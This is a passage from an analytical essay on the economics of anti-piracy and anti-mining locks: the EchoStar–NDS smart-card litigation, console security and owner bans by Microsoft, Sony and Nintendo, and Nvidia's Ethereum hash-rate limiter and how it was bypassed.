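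NDS replied that descriptions of weaknesses in EchoStar's system had been online since 1998. Its lawyer, Darrin Snyder, argued that EchoStar "just wants someone to pay for their card swap", according to Next TV's *Jury Mulls Value of Satellite Pirates' Booty*. He pointed to an EchoStar executive's testimony that Charlie Ergen, the company's chief, thought the hardware should "last forever". If the testimony was accurate, EchoStar's management had not planned for the upkeep that DirecTV treated as routine.

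In May 2008 the jury found that NDS had violated the Communications Act and California law, but rejected EchoStar's racketeering and Digital Millennium Copyright Act claims. It set actual damages on each of two counts at $45.69, the cost of one smart card according to Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case*. NDS described the violation as a single incident with a test card. An appeals court later noted that the jury had rejected EchoStar's central claim, which concerned a December 2000 internet posting that EchoStar blamed for the damage to its security, according to California Attorney's Fees' *Special Fee-Shifting Statutes*.

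In its *Amended Final Judgment* of February 2012, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California awarded EchoStar a total of $1,922.01 and kept an injunction that barred NDS from intercepting EchoStar's signal. It also ordered EchoStar to pay NDS $17.9 million in legal fees. EchoStar recovered nothing from Tarnovsky, one of the individual defendants.

The jury therefore found that NDS had broken the law, but not that it had caused the wave of piracy. The court had also limited the claims to acts no more than three years before the original complaint of June 2003, so the verdict did not settle what NDS did before June 2000.

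A similar accusation, which remains unproven, surfaced a month after the final judgment. The BBC's Panorama programme alleged that NDS had leaked the codes of ONdigital (later ITV Digital), which used cards from Canal+'s technology company. Advanced Television's *NDS denies BBC pay-TV hack claims* (2012) reported that NDS denied this and said it had used a pirate website under its control to track and catch hackers.

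### How well the cards held

Smart cards were a poor lock if judged by how soon they were first broken, even though large sums were at risk. Pirates defeated several generations of cards in Britain and the United States, and they could get past DirecTV's for about four years before Black Sunday.

The cards did much better at keeping most people paying. DirecTV claimed about 9.5 million subscribers in early 2001, so 100,000 pirates would equal roughly 1% of its subscriber count and 300,000 about 3%. It added more than a million subscribers in each of the next three years. To keep most people paying, the operators repeatedly paid for new cards, countermeasures and lawsuits. DirecTV did so despite an operating loss of $222 million in 2001.

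Many viewers would have avoided pirate cards even if DirecTV had been less active, because a card cost several hundred dollars, could stop working overnight and was illegal for Americans to use. A broadcaster also could not be certain to fix its security in time. ITV Digital's cards were widely compromised and it went out of business, although it had also taken on an expensive contract for football rights, and nobody has cleanly separated the two causes.

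### From copied cards to copied streams

In its 2006 report, NDS described how people could copy a programme once it left the protected system and pass it on in its original quality, which new cards could not prevent. By 2025–26 this had become the main form of pay television piracy. A pirate with only one working subscription can capture the unscrambled picture and stream it over the internet to any number of viewers, who need no card and often no special box.

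When a pirate stream comes from a paying account, the operator still loses subscriptions even though its card may be working perfectly, and replacing millions of cards does not stop the stream. Operators and sports leagues instead hide marks in the picture to identify the account, cut it off, and ask courts or regulators to make internet providers block the pirate's servers. Authorities in Britain, Italy and Spain use such blocking. It relies on internet companies that lose nothing when a football match leaks but may lose customers when a block hits a legitimate website by mistake.

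## Game consoles, whose makers earn on every game sold

A console maker earns most of its money from game sales after the customer has bought the console. Microsoft, Sony and Nintendo each run the main download store on their own consoles and normally keep 30% of the price when a customer buys another publisher's game there. They also sell their own games and charge for online play. Because a console runs only software that its maker has signed, publishers cannot sell games for it without paying the maker.

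### Selling the machine at a loss

Console makers seldom disclose what they earn on hardware, and the clearest account comes from court testimony. In May 2021, Microsoft vice president Lori Wright testified in a lawsuit by Epic Games, the publisher of Fortnite, over Apple's commission on iPhone apps. Epic's lawyer asked what margin Microsoft earned on consoles. "We don't. We sell the consoles at a loss," she replied, according to Video Games Chronicle, adding that Microsoft had never made a profit on one. Microsoft then described consoles as "traditionally a hardware subsidy model", with the profit in games and online subscriptions, in a statement printed by Pure Xbox (2021). Phil Spencer, the head of Microsoft's games business, later put the subsidy at $100 to $200 per console, GamesRadar reported.

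Wright had a reason to stress the loss, because Microsoft also charges a 30% commission. She told the court that the commission was "required for us to even build the console", according to TweakTown. Apple asked the judge to find her not credible because she had produced no documents, but the judge believed her, in part because the admission was unflattering to Microsoft.

A 2019 Microsoft analysis that came out during the trial estimated that Sony was losing 34% on hardware late in the life of the PlayStation 4, while Nintendo was making 6% on the Switch, according to Axios' *Gaming console losses are a hot topic at Epic v. Apple trial* (2021). Microsoft competes with both companies, and its estimate for Sony is hard to reconcile with what David Gibson, a games industry analyst, told Axios: Sony's consoles usually lose money for most of their life and turn profitable near the end. Sony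 said that its next console, the PlayStation 5, broke even after a loss-making first year, according to Boing Boing (2022).

### What one pirate costs

In *Keeping Secrets In Hardware*, a 2002 talk about breaking into the first Xbox, Andrew Huang, then at MIT, estimated that Microsoft lost $100 to $200 on each console, the same range that Spencer gave 20 years later. Huang thought that Microsoft earned about $7 on another publisher's game and three or four times as much on one of its own. He concluded that Microsoft broke even after an owner bought about 20 games, or more than $1,000 of software. That is slightly high on his own figures. If owners bought one Microsoft game for every two from other publishers, Microsoft would earn an average of $12 to $14 a game and recover a $200 loss after 15 to 18 games.

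At a 30% commission, the maker now earns $18 on a $60 game from another publisher, so it recovers a subsidy of $100 to $200 after 6 to 12 games. The table applies the same $18 per game to an owner who plays 20 copied games. It compares a maker that loses $150 on each console, the middle of Spencer's range, with one that earns $18 on each, about 6% of a $300 console.

| Owner who plays 20 copied games | Maker that loses $150 on each console | Maker that earns $18 on each console |
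|---|---|---|
| Would otherwise have bought all 20 | Loses $360 | Loses $360 |
| Would otherwise have bought 5 | Loses $90 | Loses $90 |
| Bought the console only because the games were free | Loses $150 | Gains $18 |

The subsidy doesn't appear in the top two rows because those owners would have bought the console anyway. It matters in the bottom row, where a broken lock brings extra console sales. If the maker sells the hardware below cost, those sales increase its stake in defending the lock.

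These figures leave out the other publishers, who lose up to $42 on each copied $60 game and could stop making games for a console that pirates have unlocked. Marc Whitten, who ran Microsoft's online service Xbox Live, gave protecting publishers as one reason for acting against pirates, saying "we protect our partners" in VentureBeat's *Microsoft’s Xbox Live chief on banning modders and browsing Facebook photos*.

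### Work before launch

Microsoft released the first Xbox, which Andrew Huang described as a billion-dollar investment, in November 2001. By the following August, Huang had extracted the secret key that protected it. Microsoft had built the console largely from PC parts. It hid the startup code and the key in one chip, but the key was exposed on a connection to another chip, where Huang could record it. Every Xbox used the same key, so reading it from one console exposed them all. To replace the key, Microsoft had to pay for a new chip and wait for the factory to make it.

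XboxDevWiki's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* lists copied games, unlicensed software and the Linux operating system as things Microsoft wanted to keep off the console. Microsoft used one lock against all three, which unnecessarily gave pirates, hobby programmers and Linux enthusiasts alike a reason to defeat it.

Microsoft took a different approach to the Xbox One, which it launched in 2013. In 2009, some shops openly charged about $100 to modify an Xbox to play copied games, according to Digital Trends, so the work paid for itself after two games. In his 2019 talk on the Xbox One, Tony Chen said an attack should cost more than ten games, or about $600, because piracy can threaten a company's existence, 3mdeb reported. 3mdeb's example is Sega, which stopped making consoles in 2001, although it also had other troubles.

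The $600 is what an attack would cost the attacker, not what Microsoft spent. Ten copied games save the owner $600 but, at a 30% commission, cost Microsoft only $180. Many owners would have gladly paid $180 for an attack that saved them $600, so the lock had to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. Most of that gain came at the expense of other publishers.

Microsoft's engineers decided to trust only the main processor, whose circuits were too small for an owner to alter at a reasonable price. They assumed that the owner could read or change everything on the disc, the hard drive and the memory chips, and could attach equipment to any pin. A separate security processor on the chip controls each stage of start-up and makes each key available only while the console needs it. Fuses on the same chip prevent an owner from returning to older software with a known flaw. Microsoft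 accepted that someone with a semiconductor laboratory's tools might still get in.

Microsoft also gave hobbyists less reason to attack the console. An Xbox One owner can register for a developer account and run their own software in a separate mode. One commenter on Hacker News, an online forum, recalled a Microsoft developer describing this as a deliberate deterrent. Others thought it left the forum's readers little reason to attack the console, since pirates could also find most of its games on the PC. These are opinions, but they suggest that weak demand for hacks explains some of the security record that Chen credited to design.

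Markus Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One's startup code in 2026 by interfering with the chip's power supply at two precise moments. He had to build new tools to observe what the chip was doing, according to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026). Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* called it the first successful attack at that level in roughly 12 years. Microsoft cannot correct the code in consoles it has already sold, but it was working on defenses against this kind of attack long before 2026. Weston's 2018 slides list protection against such interference in the Xbox One X, a later model. If a forum commenter is right that the attack works only on the 2013 machines and would spread only if somebody made and sold an illegal add-on, few owners will ever use it.

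| Console | On sale from | Opened | Where the weakness lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Xbox | November 2001 | 2002 | A shared key that an attacker could read between two chips |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | 2010 | Software flaws, then an error in Sony's signatures |
| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | By 2018 | Old versions of the system software |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | 2026 | Starting code in the chip |
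| Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | Starting code in the chip |

All five makers had large sums at stake, and their locks held for anywhere from less than a year to more than 12 years. The PlayStation 4 is the closest match to the Xbox One because it launched in the same month, was also sold at a subsidised price and had much the same games. Chen counted it as unbroken in 2019, but hobbyists had already run copied games on PlayStation 4s that lacked Sony's updates. Sony had no equivalent of Microsoft's developer mode.

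The Switch's flawed lock is harder to explain by how much Nintendo had at stake. Nintendo earns the full margin on its own very popular games, but the flaw was in startup code that Nvidia had written for a chip it also used in other products. Gibson told Axios that Nintendo breaks even early on its consoles because it uses existing technology. That choice probably also weakened the lock, since Nintendo relied on a supplier that made its money on chips and had little to lose from copied games.

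In *The Power of Physical Access*, Trent (2019) used the Switch to argue that anti-copying measures will always fail against people who have the device in their hands, even if they have almost no money. The Xbox One's lock lasted throughout the period when Microsoft was selling games mainly for that console, which is when the company had the most to lose, though Trent may eventually be right about every console.

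### Work after a break

Microsoft could not easily repair the Xbox 360s that people had modified to play copied discs, but it could refuse to connect them to Xbox Live. It warned owners of this on 13 November 2008. A year later it confirmed to The Register that it had removed "a small percentage" of more than 20 million members (*Microsoft boots modders off Xbox Live*, 2009). Newspapers estimated 600,000 to one million, according to MCV. A law firm hoping to represent banned owners wrote of "tens of thousands", according to MTLR's *Microsoft Bans ‘Modded’ XBoxes from XBox Live* (2009). Microsoft never released the number, but Whitten told VentureBeat, "It wasn't a million people".

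If Microsoft did ban 600,000 owners, and each would otherwise have bought 5 to 20 of the games they copied, the lost commission at $18 a game would be $54 million to $216 million over the consoles' lives. A ban costs Microsoft very little by comparison, mainly the $50 a year that some of those owners paid for online play. The bans had some force because more than two-thirds of Xbox 360 owners used Xbox Live. They also coincided with the release of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, which took the service to a record two million simultaneous users. But a banned console could still play copied games offline, and Microsoft had to repeat the bans, which The Guardian described as a sweep that took place every November.

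The PlayStation 3 originally let owners install Linux. In January 2010 the hacker George Hotz announced that he had used this feature to get past some of the console's protections, and Sony responded by removing it in a software update on 1 April. Owners who refused the update lost access to online play. In December a group called fail0verflow showed that Sony had reused a number that should have been different for every signature, so anyone could calculate the secret key and sign software as Sony. Members of the group argued that hackers had mostly left the console alone until Sony removed Linux.

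Hotz published another key in January 2011, and Sony sued him within days. He settled in April and accepted a permanent order against further work on Sony's products. Sony also issued updates with new keys and corrected signatures to fix an error made before launch. The updates protected newer games and consoles, but Sony could not remove the published keys from the internet or force anyone to update a console that stayed offline.

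Nintendo had the same problem with the Switch. When researchers published the flaw in April 2018, Nintendo had sold nearly 18 million consoles with the faulty code burned into the chip. Within months it was selling units with corrected code, and it later moved to a revised chip. It eventually sold more than 150 million Switches, so nearly nine in ten had the correction. The early units remained permanently vulnerable. In 2020 a group called Team Xecuter began selling add-ons that could unlock the newer consoles, although the buyer had to solder one inside the machine.

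Nintendo then went after the sellers. In 2021 it sued Gary Bowser, a member of Team Xecuter, seeking $2,500 for each device sold plus damages for copyright infringement, according to York University. The group had presented itself as a supporter of the right to repair, but its commercial sales weakened that defense. The United States was already prosecuting Bowser, who had been under arrest since September 2020. He pleaded guilty, and in February 2022 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. He also agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in the criminal case and $10 million in the civil one. He is unlikely ever to earn that much, so Nintendo benefited by deterring other sellers, and taxpayers funded much of the work through the criminal prosecution.

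In February 2024 Nintendo sued the company behind Yuzu, a free emulator that let PCs run games written for the Switch console. Yuzu's users didn't need a Switch, so Nintendo couldn't stop them by improving later consoles. Nintendo alleged that people had downloaded more than a million illegal copies of one Zelda game before its release. At $70 each, a million lost sales would come to $70 million, or $7 million if only one downloader in ten would have bought the game. Yuzu's developers settled within about a week, agreeing to pay $2.4 million, and stopped distributing the program.

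Nintendo started earlier with its next console, the Switch 2, which went on sale in June 2025. The console rejected the MIG Flash, a reprogrammable cartridge that imitates a genuine game, but Nintendo Wire reported that the cartridge's makers got around this with an update after a few days. Twelve days after launch, according to Tom's Hardware, Nintendo was cutting off consoles that had used the cartridge. Nintendo Wire reported that the MIG Flash ran Switch 2 games, but Retro Handhelds reported that it ran only games for the older Switch and that nobody had publicly broken into the new console. If Retro Handhelds is right, Nintendo's locks on the Switch 2 were still working, and the bans protected the older Switch's game format, which pirates had opened years before.

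After a console's lock was broken, spending by Nintendo and its rivals mostly just reduced the number of pirates. The companies could keep the flaw out of new units, make copying inconvenient and drive sellers out of business, but the consoles already in people's homes remained hackable. Microsoft's spending on the Xbox One before 2013 prevented a public break for more than a decade, which none of the later measures could do.

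### What honest owners pay

Microsoft dropped a planned daily internet check for the Xbox One before the console went on sale, to avoid losing buyers. In May 2013 one of its executives said he believed the console would need to connect to the internet once every 24 hours, and the company also planned limits on used games. Techdirt's *Xbox One Release* attacked the plan and Microsoft's inability to explain it. In GameSpot's *Xbox One*, Spencer defended the design by arguing that people were always connected anyway. Sony promised that the PlayStation 4 would have no such restrictions, and on 19 June Microsoft announced that it was changing its rules. The daily check therefore played no part in the Xbox One's record.

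Bans can also affect people who never copied a game. Game Informer (2009) warned that an unofficial storage device was enough to get an Xbox 360 banned. GameSpot's *Xbox Live purged of up to 1 million users* reported that CNET had found about 74 modified and banned consoles for sale on Craigslist in the San Francisco area alone. Anyone who bought one without knowing its history got a machine that could not play online. Microsoft answered complaints by pointing out that piracy was illegal and that its terms of use forbade modification, which is a fair reply to someone who plays copied discs but not to someone who bought the console afterwards.

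Nintendo's system of identifying cartridges creates a similar risk. Each cartridge carries its own code, and Nintendo can treat the same code appearing online in two places as evidence of a copy, so a player who copies a cartridge and sells the original can get the buyer banned. Techdirt's *Nintendo Is Already Punishing Switch 2 Users Over Piracy ‘Suspicions’* considered such false positives likely and objected to punishing owners who said they had copied only their own games. Android Authority's *Nintendo is banning Switch 2 users for piracy* (2025) made a related complaint on behalf of people who copy games to preserve them. Nintendo had not commented when the bans began, but it had already changed its user agreement so that it could disable consoles permanently, as TechNave's *Nintendo bans Switch 2 consoles over MiG flash cartridge use* pointed out. In practice, banned consoles could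 still play games offline.

In September 2026, some owners said Nintendo had banned them although they had never used pirated games. Corsetti (2026), in *Nintendo bans Switch 2 consoles despite owners avoiding pirated games*, found at least 150 people reporting blocked consoles on RedNote, a Chinese social network, but could not establish why. Nobody outside Nintendo can check how many of them were telling the truth. If they were, the penalty is severe, because banned owners cannot download games they have already bought or install Game-Key Cards, which contain permission to download a game instead of the game itself. Switching to another account doesn't help, because the ban applies to the hardware.

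A wrongful ban costs the maker money too, because it closes the download store to a paying customer. If the maker earns $18 a game, banning an honest owner who would have bought 20 more games loses it $360, as much as it loses to four pirates who would otherwise have bought five games each. Nintendo earns more than $18 a game on its own titles, so it has a financial reason to investigate complaints about wrongful bans, at least when it believes the customer.

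## Nvidia's mining limiter, a lock against paying customers

In February 2021 Nvidia began selling a gaming graphics card that ran at about half speed when its owner used it to mine cryptocurrency. Console makers lose game sales to pirates, but miners paid for their graphics cards and often bought dozens. Because the lock restricted some of Nvidia's keenest customers, the company's incentive to defend it is much harder to work out than DirecTV's or Nintendo's.

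### Why miners bought gaming cards

Ethereum is a public network that records payments and contracts, and its currency is ether. Until September 2022, it paid new ether to people whose computers won a continuous guessing contest, called mining. Each miner's share of the reward depended on how many guesses, or hashes, their machines made per second compared with everyone else's. Miners measured this speed in millions of hashes per second (MH/s).

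Ethereum's designers wanted ordinary computers to compete with purpose-built mining chips, so they made each guess depend on memory, with 64 reads of 128 bytes from random places in a data set of several gigabytes. Gaming cards were good at this because they have very fast memory. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* listed the RTX 3080, a gaming card that Nvidia released in 2020, at 98 million guesses a second (98 MH/s). At 8,192 bytes per guess, that requires reading about 800 gigabytes a second. The card's rated maximum is 760, so miners were evidently running the memory faster than its official speed.

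Ether rose from about $130 in January 2020 to more than $4,000 in May 2021. Nvidia's Ampere generation of gaming cards went on sale in September 2020. Its RTX 3080 mined twice as fast as the best gaming card of the previous generation and used less electricity. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is halving the hash rate of RTX 3060* reported concern that cheaper Ampere cards would be just as effective when miners connected many together. Chips were already scarce, and gamers struggled to find a card at the normal price.

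### How the limiter worked

Nvidia announced the limiter on 18 February 2021, a week before it released a cheaper Ampere card, the RTX 3060. In the company's announcement, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) wrote that the card's driver would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut mining speed by around 50%, while games would run normally.

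Since miners could replace the driver, Nvidia did not rely on it alone. Nvidia's Brian Del Rizzo said there was also "a secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. The card accepted only drivers and firmware signed by Nvidia. These signatures kept miners from tampering with the detection software but did not make the detection more accurate.

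With its mining speed halved, a card could still pay for itself, but it took longer. In March 2021, an RTX 3060 without the limit earned about $5 a day in profit (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). The table uses that figure and the card's $329 list price to estimate payback times, assuming that profit falls in proportion to speed and that the price of ether doesn't change.

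| Mining speed | Profit per day | Days to pay for the card |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5.00 | 66 |
| 70% | $3.50 | 94 |
| 50% | $2.50 | 132 |

Buyers often had to pay far more than the list price in 2021, which lengthened all three payback periods. Even so, a miner who expected ether to keep rising could reasonably buy a half-speed card.

### What Nvidia earned from miners

Nvidia introduced the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor, or CMP, at the same time. These cards had no display outputs, so they were useless for games. Wuebbling said they did not meet the specifications of a gaming card and would not reduce the supply for gamers. If so, Nvidia was earning money from chips it could not have sold to gamers.

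Without the limiter, miners had little reason to want Nvidia's mining cards. AnandTech listed the fastest model, the 90HX, at 86 MH/s and 320 watts, compared with 98 MH/s and 224 watts for the RTX 3080. It thought the 90HX would make financial sense only at about $600. A limiter that cut the RTX 3080 to 49 MH/s would make it slower than the 90HX, but the RTX 3080 had no limiter when the mining cards appeared.

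The revenue figures come from NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* and from reports of its results by CoinDesk (2021) and Cryptonewz (2022). The first figure is the year's total of $550 million minus the other three quarters.

| Quarter | Revenue from mining cards |
|---|---|
| February to April 2021 | $155 million |
| May to July 2021 | $266 million |
| August to October 2021 | $105 million |
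| November 2021 to January 2022 | $24 million |
| February to April 2022 | "Nominal" |
| May to July 2022 | "Nominal" |

Nvidia had forecast $400 million in sales for the second of these quarters and fell $134 million short. Sales then dropped by about 60% in the quarter when mining software recovered much of the limited gaming cards' speed. The timing suggests that miners went back to gaming cards, but China had also cracked down on mining that spring, and miners there were selling used equipment.

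Nvidia's $550 million in mining-card sales that year was about 2% of its revenue. Gaming brought in $12.46 billion, and Nvidia said it had "limited visibility" into how much of the demand for its cards came from mining. If miners accounted for more than 4.4% of gaming revenue, they spent more on gaming cards than on mining cards.

### Nvidia's stake in the limiter

A broken limiter could help or hurt Nvidia's sales, depending on whether gaming cards were in short supply. Suppose that Nvidia earns $150, an invented figure, on every gaming or mining card, and that a miner buys one gaming card because the limiter has failed.

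| Supply of gaming cards | Miner would otherwise have bought a mining card | Miner would otherwise have bought nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sold out | Nvidia loses $150 | No change |
| Unsold cards in the shops | No change | Nvidia gains $150 |

When gaming cards are sold out, a miner who buys one takes it from a gamer, so Nvidia sells no more gaming cards and may lose the sale of a mining card. The miner's purchase is an extra sale only when shops have plenty of cards. In early 2021, Nvidia therefore had little to lose by directing cards to gamers, and it could gain some mining card sales. By the summer of 2022, demand had collapsed, and a working limiter could only reduce its sales.

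Nvidia also had reasons for the limiter that don't appear in its sales figures. Gamers had bought its cards for years and would presumably remain customers after mining ended, and many of them blamed miners for the shortage. Miners were also likely to sell their used gaming cards when mining became unprofitable, and these would compete with new ones, whereas CMPs could not be resold to gamers.

Nvidia's gaming revenue fell 44% in a single quarter, to $2.04 billion in May to July 2022, according to FXStreet's *Nvidia cites limited visibility into crypto mining's impact on Q2 results* (2022). The drop of about $1.6 billion was nearly three times what mining cards brought in over the previous year. Nvidia blamed "challenging market conditions", and its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company could not estimate how much lower demand from miners had contributed. Games and personal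 computers were also selling less after the pandemic. Nvidia reported that gaming revenue for the full year fell 27%, to $9.07 billion. The limiter did not prevent a slump, although the fall might have been worse without it.

No customer or government could fine Nvidia for a broken limiter. Nvidia probably still had something to lose in 2021, because of goodwill and the risk of a slump, but the amount was small for a company with $26.9 billion in revenue, and it shrank as cards became easier to buy.

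### The earlier mining boom

Nvidia had already been through one mining boom, in 2017, and the way it reported that boom to investors led to a fine and a long lawsuit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what American companies tell investors, described the company's response to the boom in its order *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022). Ether rose from under $10 to nearly $800 during 2017, and some of Nvidia's sales staff, particularly in China, reported that miners were behind much of the new demand for gaming cards. Senior managers wanted to sell to miners while protecting the supply for gamers, so the company launched a line of mining processors but did not restrict its gaming cards.

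Nvidia's gaming revenue grew 52% year over year in the second quarter of fiscal 2018 and 25% in the third. Employees' estimates indicated that mining was a significant factor in this growth. Nvidia's quarterly reports disclosed that mining had raised sales in the part of the business that sold mining processors but did not mention its effect on gaming. The SEC concluded that this gave investors the false impression that mining had little effect on gaming.

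On 6 May 2022, Nvidia agreed to pay $5.5 million, about five hours of its fiscal 2018 revenue, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The violations the SEC charged required only negligence, not intent.

Investors had already sued in 2018, after Nvidia's shares fell 28.5% over two trading sessions that November. A judge dismissed the case in 2021, an appeals court revived it in 2023, and in March 2026 a judge allowed it to proceed as a class action. The class covers people who bought shares between 10 August 2017 and 15 November 2018, according to Bloomberg Law's *NVIDIA Investors Gain Class Status in Crypto Mining Suit* (2026).

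Nvidia has agreed to pay $290 million under a settlement filed on 24 November 2026, which the court still has to approve. Nvidia says its insurers will pay most of the money, and the investors' lawyers want up to $62 million of it, according to The Block's *Nvidia agrees to $290 million settlement over crypto mining disclosures* (2026). Nvidia still denies wrongdoing, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia agrees to $290 million settlement over 2018 crypto mining GPU sales* noted.

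Both cases concern what Nvidia told investors, and neither punished it for selling to miners. They still gave it a reason to separate miners from gamers, because a company that sells each group its own cards can explain its revenue. In its commentary on the year to January 2022, Nvidia warned about its limited visibility, then said that nearly all its desktop Ampere gaming cards had the limiter. This might reassure investors even if the limiter worked poorly, much as British banks could point to their security modules in court.

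### From launch to the end of mining

The speeds in this table are shares of what the same card could do without a limiter.

| Date | Event | Speed on a limited card | What Nvidia did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | RTX 3060 goes on sale | About 50% | Nothing needed |
| Mid-March 2021 | Nvidia's own test driver leaves out the limit | Up to 100% in some set-ups | Withdrew the driver within about a day of the first reports, and shipped revised RTX 3060s two months later |
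| Late May 2021 | Revised RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti reach shops | About 50% | Extended the limiter to nearly all new desktop Ampere gaming cards |
| August 2021 | The mining program NBMiner gets round part of the limit | About 70% | Put a stricter limiter in new models in January 2022, five months later |
| 7 May 2022 | The mining company NiceHash releases a full unlock | 100% on most models | Announced no repair |
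| 15 September 2022 | Ethereum stops using mining | No longer relevant | Issued a driver without the limit in October, according to hardware news sites |

The March driver, version 470.05, went to software developers and people testing early versions of Windows. Two German hardware sites found that it let the RTX 3060 mine at full speed. Nvidia said it had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew the driver, but copies were already on other websites. The driver had a genuine signature and no expiry date, so the cards would accept it indefinitely. Smith pointed out that before this release, miners had no unrestricted RTX 3060 driver to go back to.

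The damage was smaller than it first appeared. The driver ran on Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux. At least one other check, on the width of the connection between the card and the computer, still worked. Miners often attach many cards to one machine through narrow connections, which gaming PCs rarely use.

Nvidia could not withdraw the driver from people who already had it, so it changed the cards. RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May 2021 needed a newer driver than the March version. In the same month Nvidia announced that newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards would also mine slowly. It told Japanese investors that these cards would be labelled "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Cards it had already sold kept their full mining speed.

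NBMiner left the limiter in place and adjusted the card's workload to keep mining just below the level that triggered it. Other programs used the card's spare capacity to mine a second currency. An RTX 3080 restored to 70% of its full mining speed ran at roughly 69 MH/s instead of 49.

In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia and demanded that the company remove the limiter from its cards. Nvidia confirmed the theft but did not remove the limiter. NiceHash released its full unlock less than three months later. No public evidence links the unlock to the theft, and the first version of the unlock did not work on the newest models, which had the stricter limiter.

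The unlock arrived when mining was already becoming less attractive. Ether lost more than half its value between early May and mid-June 2022, and Ethereum's developers were preparing to end mining. If Nvidia had taken two months to release a revised card, as it did in 2021, the card would have reached shops about two months before mining ended.

From June 2021 to mid-September 2022, a card with the limiter could mine at an average of about 75% of its full speed, assuming that miners adopted each new program immediately. Someone who kept using an ordinary mining program from 2021 would have stayed at half speed.

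### AMD's refusal

AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in gaming graphics cards, decided not to build a limiter. In March 2021, shortly before the company released a new card, its product manager Nish Neelalojanan told journalists that AMD would not block any kind of work on its cards, including mining. He said AMD had designed the cards for games and they were not ideal for mining.

He had a technical point. AMD's cards of that generation had slower memory than Nvidia's fastest models and compensated with a large cache, which stores data on the chip itself. Games use the same data repeatedly, so the cache saves many trips to memory. Ethereum mining read from random places in several gigabytes of data, so the cache hardly helped, and AMD's best gaming cards mined at roughly 60 to 65 MH/s.

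In January 2022 AMD went further with the RX 6500 XT, a cheap card with only 4 gigabytes of memory. Ethereum's data set had outgrown 4 gigabytes about a year earlier, so the card was nearly useless for mining it. AMD presented this as an advantage for gamers, although reviewers complained that some games also needed more memory. The design needed no detection, signatures or updates, and later mining software could not add memory.

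AMD faced the same miners and angry gamers as Nvidia, but it refused to build a limiter and did not obviously suffer for it. Demand for a limiter was therefore not strong enough to force every maker to build one. However, Nvidia sold far more cards than AMD and had already had to explain one mining boom to its investors. It may also have wanted a market for its new mining cards. Nvidia chose to build its limiter, which suggests that it expected some benefit, but this is weak evidence of how much it was prepared to spend on upkeep.

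### Little reason to try, or a difficult task

Several facts suggest that Nvidia did not try very hard. It aimed to halve mining speed, although a working detector could have cut it by 90%. It announced a limit only on Ethereum mining, although miners could also earn money from other cryptocurrencies using graphics cards. Mining programs ran at 70% of full speed for about nine months, and existing cards remained exposed throughout. Nvidia announced nothing after the full unlock. It also does not appear to have sued anyone for bypassing the limiter, whereas Nintendo sued sellers of console add-ons.

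Each of these facts has another explanation. If a stricter detector wrongly slowed down one card in 1,000, then out of 10 million cards, 10,000 would be slower than their owners had paid for, and a 90% cut would hurt those owners much more than a 50% cut. Nintendo's lawsuits relied on laws against copying, but mining involves no copying. And a repair in the summer of 2022 would have restricted an activity that was about to end.

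Detecting mining is also difficult. A graphics card receives instructions and fetches data, and nothing in them identifies their purpose. Wuebbling noted in the announcement that owners used Nvidia's programmable cards for weather simulation, gene sequencing and deep learning. A detector has to infer mining from a pattern, such as constant random reads from a large block of memory. Other programs can produce similar patterns, and miners can change theirs. A console only has to check a signature, which is much easier. Rules about what an AI chip may compute would face the same problem as the limiter.

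Nvidia also lacked the console makers' most useful tool after a break, the threat of cutting off online service. Miners had no such service to lose and no reason to install new drivers, since the old ones still worked for mining. Nvidia could therefore put a stronger limiter only in cards it had not yet sold, which helps explain why its responses took two to five months.

Developers of mining software could earn a lot by defeating the limiter. If a million cards each earned $3.50 a day and the mining program kept 1%, a common fee, its developers would collect $35,000 a day, or nearly $13 million a year. These figures are illustrative, and mining income varied widely, but potential income on this scale explains why several teams worked on the limiter at once. A hobbyist who unlocks a console for the challenge has no comparable income.

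The driver mistake does not help decide between the two explanations. Some readers of Smith's article found the mistake suspiciously convenient for miners, but Nvidia quickly withdrew the driver and then replaced the affected model at some expense. Companies with a great deal to lose also make careless errors, as Sony did when it reused a signature number on the PlayStation 3. At most, the mistake suggests that Nvidia had no reliable test for the limiter before releasing a driver, which is weak evidence of how much care the limiter received.

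Nvidia's internal records would be much more informative. If its engineers had a tested detector that defeated NBMiner in the autumn of 2021 and managers decided not to ship it, low incentive would be the better explanation. If every detector they tried either missed the miners or slowed down legitimate programs, the task was too hard. The number of engineers assigned to the limiter would also help, especially if it fell as cards returned to the shops. So would prelaunch test results. If Nvidia knew miners could easily recover 70% and launched anyway, it probably wanted the announcement more than the limit.

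It could also help to compare the limiter with locks that protect Nvidia's own prices, such as those that stop cheaper cards from doing a professional card's work. The shareholder lawsuit probably won't supply the missing records, because it concerns sales in 2017 and 2018, before the limiter existed.

The public evidence suggests that the limiter failed more because the task was difficult than because Nvidia had little at stake. Nvidia revised its cards within two months in 2021, when it had some reason to care, and miners still recovered most of their speed by August. Its small stake may explain why it tolerated the programs that restored 70% of mining speed for so long and did not respond to the full unlock. But by May 2022 little mining remained to prevent, so either explanation could account for its inaction.

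## Locks that governments and studios asked manufacturers to build

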